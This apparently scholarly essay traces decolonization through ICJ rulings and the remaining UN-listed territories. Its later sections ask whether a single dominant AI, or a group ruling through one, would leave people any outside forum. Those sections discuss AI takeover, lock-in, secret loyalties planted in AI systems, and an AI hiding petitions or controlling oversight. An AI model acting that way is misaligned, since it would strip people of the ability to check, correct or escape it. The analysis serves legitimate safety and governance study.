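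Yet the choice of cases can bias the answer. Researchers study Algeria because the UN debated it for years, which makes the UN look important, while those who choose Portugal because it held out make the UN look weak. The best tests of the norm-cascade explanation would be small, quiet colonies that the ruling power could easily have kept, but far fewer historians have studied them. Thomas and Thompson also warn against starting from the known end of empire and collecting the causes that seem to lead there, an approach that leaves out Senghor's federation.

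Official papers have their own bias. The British Documents on the End of Empire Project (BDEEP) presents the end of colonial rule "as seen from the British side", as its editors acknowledge. Such a collection records what officials told each other about African politicians, but much less about what those politicians were planning. Officials were also trying to win arguments with colleagues. When the State Department cited the trend against colonies in 1945, it was competing with the War Department for control of policy, and citing world opinion helped its case. A minister who already wanted to save money could likewise tell the Cabinet that the UN left Britain no choice.

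Official records can also understate outside pressure, because a proud government may prefer to record that it acted on its own judgement. The most convincing document would come from an official who wanted to stay and could have stayed, but recommended leaving because of what other states would think. Kennedy's memorandum comes close, but he was looking for a way to keep the islands.

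## Court rulings and the territories still on the UN list

Court cases are useful evidence of whether the norm against colonial rule reached internalization, the stage at which people stop arguing about it. A government in court has to make its best public case in detail, and its opponents reply. If the norm had been internalized, a government accused of denying self-determination should have disputed only how the rule applied to its territory, not the rule itself. We can check this in cases about Namibia, Western Sahara, East Timor and the Chagos Archipelago at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court.

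### How a recommendation can become law

A treaty binds the states that join it, while customary law generally binds all states. A practice becomes customary law when states follow it consistently and do so because they believe the law requires it, a belief that lawyers call *opinio juris*. Governments routinely congratulate newly elected foreign leaders, but this isn't customary law because no one thinks the law requires it.

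Resolution 1514 was formally a recommendation, so it could not create a legal duty on its own, but it could be evidence of what states already believed their duties to be. In its *Separation of the Chagos* opinion (2019), the International Court of Justice said that judges must look at a resolution's content and the conditions of its adoption. A resolution is better evidence if it declares a right rather than makes a request, and if it passed without opposition rather than by a narrow majority.

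Lawyers disagree about whether votes can also count as behaviour. Stephen Allen's *The Chagos Advisory Opinion and the Decolonization of Mauritius* (2019) reports that they increasingly accept this. The risk is that governments could make law by voting for one thing while doing another. This matters less for colonies than for most subjects, because so many did become independent. But when a colonial power left to save money, its departure counted as behaviour without showing that it believed it had a duty to leave. Judges therefore have the same difficulty as political scientists, who must separate the norm from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

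Three of the four rulings are advisory opinions, which the Court gives at the request of a UN body. They do not bind states, although governments and other courts take them seriously as statements of the law. The East Timor case was a lawsuit between two states. A judgment in such a case binds both sides, but a state can be sued only if it has accepted the Court's authority.

### Namibia, 1971

South Africa refused to place South West Africa under UN trusteeship in 1946 and went on governing it. The General Assembly declared South Africa's League of Nations mandate over in 1966, and in 1970 the Security Council called South Africa's continued presence illegal. The Council then asked the Court what legal consequences this presence had for states. South Africa argued that mandates of this type had been close to annexation in practice, and that the UN could not revoke one without South Africa's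 consent.

In its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971*, the Court rejected both arguments. The League's founding treaty had described a "sacred trust" for peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves". The judges held that such ideas were "by definition evolutionary", so they had to read the treaty in light of later law. They called Resolution 1514 "a further important stage" in that law's development because it covered all peoples who were not yet independent. They also noted that only two of the fifteen other mandates remained under UN supervision. In their view, these developments left little doubt that the trust's ultimate aim was self-determination and independence.

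Resolution 1514 helped the judges interpret South Africa's mandate over Namibia, but it did not decide the case. South Africa's presence there was illegal because South Africa had broken the terms of the mandate, above all by refusing supervision.

According to the Court's summary, *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), the judges voted 13 to 2 that South Africa had to withdraw from Namibia immediately. They also held, by 11 to 4, that UN members must treat its presence as illegal and avoid any dealings that implied it was legal. The British and French judges, who opposed the first finding, objected to the way the UN had ended the mandate, and the French judge thought South Africa should negotiate a trusteeship agreement. South Africa's apartheid government had offered to hold a plebiscite under joint supervision with the Court, apparently because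 it thought the appearance of local consent would help its case.

The opinion gave other governments a legal reason to refuse to recognise South Africa's rule in Namibia, but it could not force the South African army to leave. South Africa stayed for almost nineteen more years, until Namibia became independent in March 1990 after a long guerrilla war and a settlement linked to the departure of Cuban troops from neighbouring Angola.

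### Western Sahara, 1975

Morocco and Mauritania both claimed the Spanish colony of Western Sahara on historical grounds. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the territory had belonged to no one when Spain colonized it and, if not, what legal ties it then had with its two neighbours. The request, reprinted in the Court's *Advisory Opinion of 16 October 1975*, was "without prejudice" to the principles of Resolution 1514.

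The judges found that the territory had not been ownerless. It had had legal ties to both neighbours, but according to the Court's summary, none of these amounted to territorial sovereignty, so they could not affect the application of Resolution 1514 or the people's right to a free choice. Even if Morocco could prove that some Saharan tribes had once owed allegiance to its sultan, their descendants would still have to be asked about the territory's future.

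However, the Court left the General Assembly some freedom. It accepted that the Assembly had sometimes acted without consulting the inhabitants, either because it did not regard them as a "people" or because it thought a vote unnecessary in the circumstances.

The Assembly had not asked the Court about a partition of Western Sahara, and Spain agreed to one only after the opinion. The historian Brad Simpson therefore goes too far when he writes in *Self-Determination, Human Rights, and the End of Empire in the 1970s* that the Court ruled against the territory's partition and annexation. Within weeks of the opinion, hundreds of thousands of Moroccans marched to the border, and Spain negotiated a handover to Morocco and Mauritania. The Polisario Front, an independence movement with Algerian support, fought both countries. The UN has been trying to organize a referendum since 1991 but has never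 held one.

### East Timor, 1995

Indonesia invaded the Portuguese colony of East Timor in December 1975 and annexed it the next year. In 1989 Australia signed a treaty with Indonesia to share the oil and gas under the sea between them. Portugal, which the UN still regarded as the administering power, sued Australia rather than Indonesia because Indonesia had not accepted the Court's authority.

In June 1995 the Court decided by 14 votes to 2 that it could not rule on Portugal's claim against Australia. It would first have had to decide whether Indonesia, which was not a party to the case, had acted lawfully. The judges nevertheless agreed with Portugal that self-determination is an obligation *erga omnes*, owed to the international community as a whole, so every state has a legal interest in it. They relied on the UN Charter, UN practice and their own earlier opinions, and did not analyse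 Resolution 1514 separately.

Australia, like Portugal, accepted that the East Timorese had a right to self-determination, so the case fits internalization better than the others. The judgment did not immediately help the East Timorese, and it probably had little to do with their later independence. Indonesia's president, Suharto, fell during a financial crisis, and his successor allowed a UN-run vote in 1999. About 78 per cent of voters chose independence. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then devastated the territory until an Australian-led force arrived, and East Timor became independent in 2002.

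### Chagos and the date of the right

The Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean was part of the British colony of Mauritius. In 1964 the United States told Britain it wanted a military facility on the largest island, Diego Garcia. The Mauritian premier, Seewoosagur Ramgoolam, preferred to lease the islands. The Court's summary, *Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius* (2019), says British ministers concluded privately that they would have to detach the islands anyway if he refused. On 23 September 1965 Ramgoolam agreed in principle to the detachment, in return for up to £3 million and a promise that the islands would be returned when Britain and the United States no longer needed them. Britain announced its support for Mauritian independence the next day. Between 1967 and 1973 it removed the islands' entire population.

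In June 2017 the Assembly voted 94 to 15, with 65 abstentions, to refer the matter to the Court, according to a case note by Rrecaj. It asked whether Britain had lawfully completed the decolonization of Mauritius in 1968 and, if not, what legal consequences followed from Britain's continued rule over the islands.

The answer depended on whether customary law already included a right to self-determination in 1965. If it did, Britain had a duty to keep the colony whole; otherwise, Britain had been free to divide it. Allen explains that Britain and the United States argued that the right became law only in 1970, when the Assembly adopted a declaration on friendly relations between states by consensus. By then Mauritius was already independent.

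The Court rejected that date. It called Resolution 1514 a "defining moment" in the consolidation of state practice and held that the resolution had a "declaratory character", meaning that it stated a customary rule. Its main evidence was that no state taking part in the vote had contested that the right existed. Some abstaining states had only wanted more time. Allen concludes that the right became law when the General Assembly adopted the resolution. The judges were less exact about the date, since a rule that the resolution declared may have been slightly older, and they only had to find that it existed before 1965 to decide the case.

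Judging by British papers, the Court's reading of the abstentions seems generous. Simpson finds that during the negotiations over the human rights covenants Britain insisted that self-determination was a principle and imposed no legal obligation. It was only while states were working on the 1970 declaration that a British official suggested there was "more to gain than lose from conceding the existence of some form of right". Officials expected the concession to do Britain little harm, because nearly all the tiny territories it still held would probably stay close to it even if they became independent. The date Britain's lawyers proposed in court was therefore roughly when the British government gave way. But a customary rule does not need every government's agreement, and by 1965 the majority behind this one was very large.

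The opinion supports the claim that 1960 was a turning point in law, but it is much weaker evidence that the Declaration sped up the end of empire. The Court noted that eighteen countries became independent in 1960 and twenty-eight more territories later in the decade, and it saw a "clear relationship" between the resolution and what followed it. Yet nearly all the new states of 1960 were independent before the December vote. Those earlier withdrawals count as state practice supporting the legal rule, but the Declaration could not have hastened them.

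The Court held that the 1965 deal was not a free and genuine expression of the people's will. Mauritius was still under British authority, so its ministers could not make an international agreement with Britain. Allen infers that only a referendum would have been enough, although the judges did not say so. They found, by 13 votes to 1, that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonization of Mauritius and had to leave the islands "as rapidly as possible". The American judge dissented because she thought the Court should not have taken up a dispute that Britain had not agreed to submit to it.

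In May 2019 the Assembly voted 116 to 6, with 56 abstentions, to demand that Britain withdraw within six months. Britain did not.

### Where the right stops

The Chagossians gained less from the opinion than Mauritius did. The Court defined the people entitled to self-determination as the population of the whole colony, so the islanders counted as part of the people of Mauritius and had no separate right to decide who should govern their islands. It treated their resettlement as a question of human rights and left it to the Assembly. The opinion also records that Britain paid £4 million in the early 1980s to settle the islanders' claims, and that the money went to 1,344 of them. To collect it, they had to sign or put a thumbprint on a form, written in English with no Creole translation, that gave up their right to return.

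Klabbers (2019) criticizes the Court for narrowing self-determination to fit decolonization "but not much else". He thinks that outside decolonization it is mostly a right to be heard and taken seriously when one's fate is at stake. This fairly describes the Chagossians' position, although no one heard them before their removal either.

Minorities inside new states had no right to leave. Indonesia's former foreign minister Subandrio, quoted by Simpson, said that self-determination applied to "the entire population of a colony as a unit" and not to ethnic groups within it. In January 1970, as Nigeria was defeating the breakaway state of Biafra, UN Secretary-General U Thant told reporters that the UN had never accepted the secession of part of a member state and, he believed, never would. Bangladesh broke away from Pakistan the following year. Simpson calls it the only successful secession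 of the Cold War, and it depended on an Indian invasion. Most governments continued to put Pakistan's territorial integrity first despite killing on a scale he describes as genocidal.

The right to self-determination also did little for people whose territory a neighbour took over. In 1962 the Netherlands handed western New Guinea to Indonesia on condition that the inhabitants would later choose their future. Indonesia organized the choice in 1969 under UN auspices, and the process is now widely regarded as fraudulent. The American ambassador in Jakarta dismissed the idea of free elections because the inhabitants were "stone age, illiterate tribal groups". Resolution 1514 had ruled out this argument in 1960. Tunisia's president, Habib Bourguiba, made a similar argument about Western Sahara in 1975, asking a French newspaper, "Self-determination for 40,000 nomads?"

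The peoples of East Timor and Western Sahara kept their legal right to self-determination because both territories had been overseas colonies of European states. Hong Kong and Macau were also European colonies, but in 1972 the UN removed them from its list at China's request, without a vote by the inhabitants. Estonia had never been on the list. In the 1970s, Estonian campaigners cited the 1960 Declaration when they appealed to UN members against Soviet rule, but Estonia became independent only as the Soviet Union collapsed.

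Simpson argues more broadly that the United States, Britain and other Western powers limited self-determination as they came to accept it, wanting it to mean little more than the end of formal colonial rule. The 1970 declaration helped them, since it allowed for "any other political status freely determined by a people" besides independence, association and integration. The Western powers rejected claims that self-determination justified armed struggle or gave new states control over foreign companies. When Australian officials considered independence for the Pacific island of Nauru, they wanted to tie it to an agreement guaranteeing phosphate supplies at fixed prices.

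The evidence that Western governments contained self-determination is good on economic questions and on East Timor. The United States voted for two Security Council resolutions calling on Indonesia to withdraw from East Timor while working to weaken them, and later voted against similar resolutions in the General Assembly. But Western governments were not alone in limiting the right. African members led the UN's condemnation of secession, which new states had as much reason to oppose as old ones, and Simpson acknowledges that there was nearly a consensus against it. The Non-Aligned Movement was also divided over both East Timor and Western Sahara.

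### What governments argued and what they did

The arguments in these cases suggest that the norm became very hard to reject openly. South Africa offered a plebiscite, and Indonesia described its annexation of East Timor as an act of self-determination. Morocco said it was recovering territory that Spain had taken from it. Britain cited the consent of Mauritian ministers and argued that the rule had become law only later. None of them claimed a general right to rule another people without its agreement, as European governments routinely had before the Second World War.

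States have not fully internalized the norm of self-determination. As late as 2018, two permanent members of the Security Council argued in court that it had not been law during the busiest decade of decolonization, though they conceded that it had since become law.

States changed their arguments more than their conduct. South Africa eventually left Namibia after a war, and Indonesia left East Timor after a change of leader. Morocco is still in Western Sahara, and Britain still governs the Chagos Islands. The rulings made these territories harder to hold, because other governments could cite the law when they refused recognition or took the other side. A strong state with a military base or a popular national claim may still find the territory well worth that opposition.

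### The seventeen territories and the disputes of 2025 and 2026

The UN's list had 64 territories in 1963 and has 17 today. Britain administers ten of them, the United States three, France two and New Zealand one. The seventeenth is Western Sahara, which has more than a third of the listed territories' combined population.

Several of the other territories have voted to keep their ties. Three-quarters of voters in Bermuda rejected independence in 1995, and large majorities in Gibraltar and the Falkland Islands have chosen to stay British. Spain claims Gibraltar and Argentina claims the Falklands, and neither accepts that the inhabitants can settle the question. In 1967 the General Assembly sided with Spain and declared that Britain had breached Assembly resolutions by holding the Gibraltar referendum. In Tokelau, which has about 1,400 people, majorities voted in 2006 and 2007 for self-government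 in free association with New Zealand, but both votes fell just short of the required two-thirds, so Tokelau remains on the UN list.

The dispute in New Caledonia is largely about who should vote. France stopped reporting on the territory in 1947, and the Assembly restored it to the list in 1986. Voters rejected independence in 2018, 2020 and 2021, but supporters of independence, most of them indigenous Kanaks, boycotted the 2021 vote. In 2024, a French plan to let more recent arrivals vote in local elections led to deadly riots. French and local politicians signed an agreement in July 2025 to create a "state of New Caledonia" within France, but the main pro-independence coalition rejected it the next month. Resolution 1541 requires the people's free choice, but it sets no minimum period of residence for settlers to count as part of the people.

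The Security Council has moved towards Morocco's position on Western Sahara. On 31 October 2025 it voted 11 to none for negotiations based on Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty. China, Russia and Pakistan abstained, and Algeria did not vote. The resolution still refers to the self-determination of the territory's people. But if the talks start from Moroccan sovereignty, they leave little room for the choice that the Court described in 1975.

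The Chagos Islands are not on the list, because Britain separated them from Mauritius and never reported on them as a separate territory. Britain at first rejected the 2019 opinion, which it had no duty to obey. In January 2021, however, an international maritime tribunal hearing a boundary case between Mauritius and the Maldives treated the opinion as having settled Mauritian sovereignty. On 22 May 2025 Britain signed a treaty that recognizes Mauritius as sovereign and keeps the base on Diego Garcia running for 99 years. Britain agreed to pay £165 million a year for the first three years and £120 million in the fourth, according to Storey's *UK to 'press ahead' with Chagos negotiations*. The British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, told Parliament in 2026 that "legal uncertainty" over such an important base was a risk not worth taking. The opinion thus seems to have become a practical problem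 for Britain's armed forces.

The treaty has not come into force. President Donald Trump criticized it in January 2026 and called it a "terrible deal" in September. Streeting then said that Britain "can't go ahead without American support", as Melley (2026) reported in *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos Islands*. *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?*, an analysis on allAfrica, links the American reversal to quarrels with London over Greenland and over using the base to attack Iran. On 4 November the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met Navin Ramgoolam, the leader of Mauritius and son of its premier in 1965. The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026) reports that they agreed only to work on a shared plan by the end of the year.

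Ramgoolam has reportedly warned Britain that legal action will become inevitable unless it settles the matter soon. The allAfrica analysis suggests that a new case could clarify Britain's obligations and add to the pressure on it. But Britain has already signed a treaty recognizing Mauritian sovereignty, and no court can order the United States to support that treaty.

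## What could replace an international forum under a single dominant AI

Mauritius could take its claim to the Chagos Islands to judges whom Britain did not control, and to the UN General Assembly, where Britain had one vote. Several writers on artificial intelligence have described a future in which no such forum would exist. They use different names for the ruling power, but all describe a single dominant AI, meaning an AI system, or a group ruling through one, that no rival can check. The end of the European empires is one of the few cases in which very large numbers of people escaped rule by much stronger governments, so it may help show what such a world would lack.

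### The argument in four steps

1. Colonized peoples regained self-rule partly by appealing to parties that their rulers did not control.
2. A single dominant AI would leave no such party anywhere.
3. An appeal could then succeed only if something inside the AI's own system did the work that outside parties had done.
4. Without such a substitute, people living under a dominant AI against their will could not regain self-rule in that way.

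The conclusion is narrower than it may look. It leaves open that people might recover by revolt, or because the ruler changed its mind.

The historical support is thin if the parties in question are only the delegates at the UN, since fear of violence and the cost of wars seem to have moved Britain and Portugal more than censure did. The support is better if other outsiders count too, including the foreign states that backed the rebels in Algeria and Mozambique. Some of the parties that mattered lived in the ruling country, such as the MPs who kept asking about the Atlantic Charter and the Portuguese officers who overthrew their own government.

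For foreign governments, the second step is true by definition, because an AI that a rival could check would not be dominant. It is less obviously true for people inside the system. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that a dominant AI would have no equivalent of the Portuguese officers, and that such an AI could exist and last.

### Rule without outsiders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the usual term for a world with one ruler, "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom sees advantages in a singleton because it could stop arms races that separate states cannot.

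He also lists ways the existence of other countries can protect against bad government in one of them. Rivals may overtake or invade the badly governed country, its people may emigrate, foreign technology may reach it, and the example of a better society may inspire reform. "These protective mechanisms would not operate in a bad singleton," he writes. The list includes no court or assembly, which suggests he thinks the existence of other societies matters more than any body in which they meet.

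Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, citing a long trend from small bands to nation-states and international organizations. Decolonization fits that trend poorly. He counts the League of Nations and the UN among the most ambitious attempts at limited world government, but the UN nearly tripled its membership in its first thirty years because large empires broke into many sovereign states.

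The economist Bryan Caplan argues that freer rival states can weaken a totalitarian regime even when they do nothing. In Econlib (2005), quoting his own chapter on totalitarianism, he observes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. He thinks succession determines whether this was inherent or an accident. A regime lasts only if its next leaders still believe in it, but a regime with freer rivals has to expose its future leaders to foreign ideas or fall behind. A world government would have no rivals, so it would not face this choice. In Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 per cent probability to a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand or more. He describes the figure as hazarding a response, and it is hard to see what evidence could make it more precise.

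The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, makes the same point by noting that outside powers overthrew Nazi Germany by force and that the example of freer countries helped undermine the Soviet bloc. Ilya Somin's essay for the Cato Institute stresses that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by emigrating.

None of these arguments depends on AI, but AI would remove the weakness that Caplan identified, since a machine need not die. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman develop this point in *AGI and Lock-In*, where lock-in means that values or institutions cannot be changed for a very long time. They argue that digital storage could preserve a detailed statement of a regime's values without error, and that AI systems as capable as people could go on applying it for millions of years, with copies checking one another for drift. The claim is about technical feasibility,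 and it assumes that engineers can give an AI stable values.

### Who would be in charge

How much of an outside party survives depends on the form that dominance takes.

An AI that ruled alone would have no person above it to persuade. Finnemore and Sikkink give legitimation, conformity and esteem as the three motives for yielding to a norm. An AI that needed nobody's support would have no use for legitimation, and without peers it would have no one to conform to. It would care about esteem only if its training had happened to make it do so.

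A state or company that ruled through AI would still consist of people. *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in 2025, describes how a small group might gain such power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally, developers could hide secret loyalties in systems that others adopted, or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. Seizing power has always required many people's cooperation, and these methods reduce the number of people needed. But members of the group could still fall out, grow old, or feel ashamed.

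In the remaining case, one AI system could become dominant without anyone seizing power. Governments, courts and the UN carry on, but the system supplies nearly everyone's news, drafts the laws, summarizes the evidence and recommends how to settle disputes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the nearest account. It describes many competing systems rather than one, but the mechanism carries over. In its scenario, democratic procedures formally persist but become less meaningful as politicians turn to AI for advice on what to legislate and even on what the law is. Oversight boards stay in place but struggle to control the systems that carry out policy, and any review of an AI's decision may rely on more AI.

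For culture, they draw a comparison with the Indigenous peoples of North America. Modern tools have helped many of these peoples make more elaborate art and spread their traditions more widely, but they remain marginal in the states around them. Resolution 1541 also left these peoples out.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that this forecast and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh both assume uninterrupted technological progress alongside a gradual loss of human power. If progress stalls, or if people react to the early losses, the later stages might not follow. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and reply that people who resist would lose ground to competitors who do not.

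### What would be left of the UN's functions

The UN gave colonized peoples an audience, a right to be heard, rival patrons, a growing number of friendly votes, and a way to damage their rulers' reputations. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each could survive under a single dominant AI.

| What the UN supplied | An AI rules by itself | A state or company rules through AI | One AI handles everyone's information and disputes |
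|---|---|---|---|
| An audience | Other subjects only, if the AI lets them communicate | Other subjects, and the rulers' own circle | The whole world in principle, but the AI selects what reaches it |
| A right to be heard | Only as a concession | Only as a concession | Yes in law, though the AI sorts and summarizes the complaints |
| Rival patrons | None | None abroad, perhaps factions among the rulers | Separate governments, all with the same adviser |
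| New voting members | None whose votes bind the ruler | None whose votes bind the ruler | Possible |
| A cost to reputation | Only if the AI's values include one | Some, among insiders | Some, if the AI reports the facts |

An AI that handles information leaves the most of the existing forum in place, but it is also the hardest arrangement to judge. Olympio could complain about the Trusteeship Council to another UN committee with different members. If one AI prepared the papers for both bodies, it could hide a petition without anyone noticing, and any complaint about this would also pass through the AI.

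The colonial powers could not create friendly voters to offset the UN's new members, but a ruler could if AI systems ever had votes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a developer can copy an AI for the price of the computing power, so a ruler could produce as many supporters as it liked.

The greatest loss would probably be rival patrons, the independent governments that could back people who question the ruler. Factions inside a ruling group are a poor replacement because they share an interest in keeping everyone else out.

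### Pressure that never went through a forum

If colonized peoples won mostly by making colonies hard to hold, losing the forum might not matter much. But they could do that because their rulers needed them. The railway strikers of French West Africa had leverage because France could not easily run the trains without them. Colonial governments relied on local clerks, chiefs and soldiers, and Portugal relied on conscripts and junior officers.

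Kulveit and colleagues argue that this sort of dependence does much to keep any government tolerable. States need their citizens' taxes, labour and military service, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this with the rentier state, which lives largely on oil revenue, needs little from most of its population, and buys the loyalty of elites and the army. An AI that did the work, earned the revenue and guarded the streets would take this independence much further. It might also predict unrest early enough to prevent it.

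This strengthens the argument considerably by explaining why there might be no equivalent of the Portuguese officers. It also suggests that the same change would close the routes that ran through the UN and most of those that did not. It applies less to a regime that has automated only some of its army and economy, because people there could still refuse to work or fight.

### Proposed substitutes

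One proposal is to keep several independent AI systems, so that people wronged by one could turn to another. The main objection is that the systems may share flaws, in which case an AI asked to judge a complaint against another could find nothing wrong. Kulveit and colleagues describe an example that did little harm. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat developed a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and systems from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1, now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. A hidden loyalty might spread between systems in the same way, or a single developer might put it into all of them on purpose.

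A constitution could instead guarantee everyone a hearing, whatever the ruler thought of the complaint. In the comments on Caplan's 2005 Econlib post, Herb Kahler proposed a planned world constitution that would restrain power and protect minorities. Another reader, James, objected that governments already disregard constitutions, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. Kahler answered that a good constitution would balance its institutions against each other, which would at least hamper a despot, and that a world government would lack the foreign enemies that despots use to justify emergency powers. James seems right about enforcement. Kahler's point about enemies is fair, though rulers have often used internal enemies instead.

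A right to a hearing also guarantees less than it seems to. The Ewe had that right for a decade but never got the frontier moved. Kulveit and colleagues expect that if AI comes to draft and interpret most law, the law could become too complex for people to use without an AI's help. A complainant might then need the ruler's own system to prepare the case against it.

A third approach would give an AI its powers for a fixed term, after which they would lapse unless people renewed them. This puts the burden of proof on the ruler, as Resolution 1514 did by ending the requirement that colonies prove they were ready for independence. The trusteeship system provides a precedent, since in 1949 the General Assembly decided that the former colony of Italian Somaliland should become independent after ten years under Italian administration, and it did so in 1960. But Italy was a defeated power, not yet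 a member of the UN, and could not have stayed on against everyone else's wishes. Someone would have to switch off an AI whose term had run out or strip it of its powers, and nobody could do that to a single dominant AI. A milder problem would arise much sooner if hospitals, power grids and armies came to depend on the system, because each renewal would then become a formality.

International institutions for AI might inspect the most powerful systems, limit their size, or require developers to report accidents. Their main use would be to prevent one system from becoming dominant. A body that cannot enforce its own rules depends on member states to act, and those states would no longer have independent power once an AI was dominant. But a body strong enough to overrule every government and company would itself be close to a world government, and Caplan names "movement in the direction of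 world government" as the great political danger.

A more modest institution could start with measurement. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much of what people read and watch comes from machines. The UN's oversight of ordinary colonies also began with statistics. The General Assembly expanded that oversight considerably against the wishes of the governments that supplied the statistics, which it could do because those governments were a minority of its members.

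All four proposals would therefore have to be in place before any AI became dominant, while several powers still existed to set them up and defend them. Kulveit and colleagues, who address the broader problem of gradual disempowerment, write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

### The talks at the end of 2026

Governments have begun to build international bodies for AI, though none resembles a forum where people can bring claims against a ruler. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to non-military uses of AI. The panel assesses evidence, and the Dialogue lets governments and others discuss AI governance. Seizing power with AI would very likely involve military uses, which neither body covers.

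The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are holding their own talks on AI. The first took place in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

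The US and Chinese governments could not agree on what to call the subject of their dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

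On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (quoted by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). In the same speech he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

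In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Each government would first need to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic damage, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

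President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's report *Доналд Тръмп*. Three days earlier, the United States had announced rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in other countries, and China had threatened countermeasures. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* notes that the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips.

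The incident channel lets two governments warn each other. Third countries and private people cannot use it, and nobody judges the messages sent through it. It supports the argument more indirectly. Two governments that watch for each other's failures are to some extent outside parties to one another, and the channel helps keep both in existence by preventing an accident from becoming a war.

### Objections to the argument

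Most of the colonies on the American mainland became independent between 1776 and the 1820s, when no body like the UN existed, so people can escape an empire without a forum. But outside powers usually played a part. French troops and ships helped the United States win at Yorktown, and Napoleon's invasion of Spain in 1808 crippled the government that ruled most of South America. The American Declaration of Independence addressed its complaints to "a candid world", although there was no assembly to receive them. These cases suggest that the first step of the argument is sound, but outside parties matter much more than the institution.

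Power may also stay divided, with no single AI ever becoming dominant. The current situation gives this some support. Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems willing to let the other win, and Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

Division among AI powers would not be enough alone, though. The European empires were rivals for centuries, and for most of that time they competed to acquire colonies rather than to free them. When the Ewe petitioned against both Britain and France, the two rivals sent a joint reply. Several AI powers might similarly prefer to respect each other's control over their own populations. Kulveit and colleagues think that competition could even make things worse, because each state would be under pressure to hand more of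 its defence and administration to AI to keep up. Colonized peoples after 1945 benefited from the presence of states that had power, or at least votes, and had no colonies to protect.

A dominant AI might also keep a fair forum because its designers had made it value one. Bostrom allows for this when he says that a good singleton could be democratic, or could deliberately preserve a variety of societies inside itself. Running the forum would take almost none of such an AI's resources, and the AI could learn from it where it was doing harm. The history of decolonization doesn't show this to be impossible, since no colonial power had its motives chosen in advance. But everyone would be relying on the designers' success, with no second chance if they had failed.

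### A forum that its ruler can abolish

A forum is a standing body in which parties the ruler does not control can hear and judge claims against the ruler. By this definition, a panel is not a forum if the AI appoints its members or can quietly rewrite its rulings. A body that works freely from day to day but that the ruler could close is harder to classify.

Many real courts are in that position. In 1952 South Africa's highest court twice ruled against the government's attempt to remove Coloured voters from the common roll. The government then enlarged both the court and the Senate, and in 1956 it succeeded in removing those voters. The court was a real forum for those four years because openly overriding it would have damaged the government's standing with white voters and with lawyers whose cooperation it wanted. The British Parliament could likewise abolish most courts by passing a law,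 but ministers who tried would have to face their own party, the civil service and the voters.

A forum can still work even if a ruler has the power to abolish it, provided that someone else can impose serious consequences for doing so. The colonial powers could not have closed the UN without consequences they were unwilling to accept. France boycotted debates on Algeria, and Britain and the United States walked out of the Committee of 24, but the UN and the committee kept meeting. If a small group ruled through AI, a few of its members might still object to closing a forum, and the others might have to take notice. An AI that ruled by itself and needed nobody would face no consequences for closing it.

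Designers might try to build an AI that could not close or override the forum. If they succeeded, the AI would not be fully dominant, because something would still check it. If the AI merely chose to keep the forum open, its users' protection would depend on the AI's values, and the forum would serve mainly to keep the AI informed. That is useful under a well-meaning ruler, but colonized peoples usually needed a forum because their ruler already knew what they wanted and had refused it.

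People could test a replacement forum by seeing whether it ever ruled against the AI on something important, and whether the AI then complied. The UN could check a colonial government's claims by sending a mission where that government let it in. Under a dominant AI, the AI might be the only source of reports on whether it had complied.
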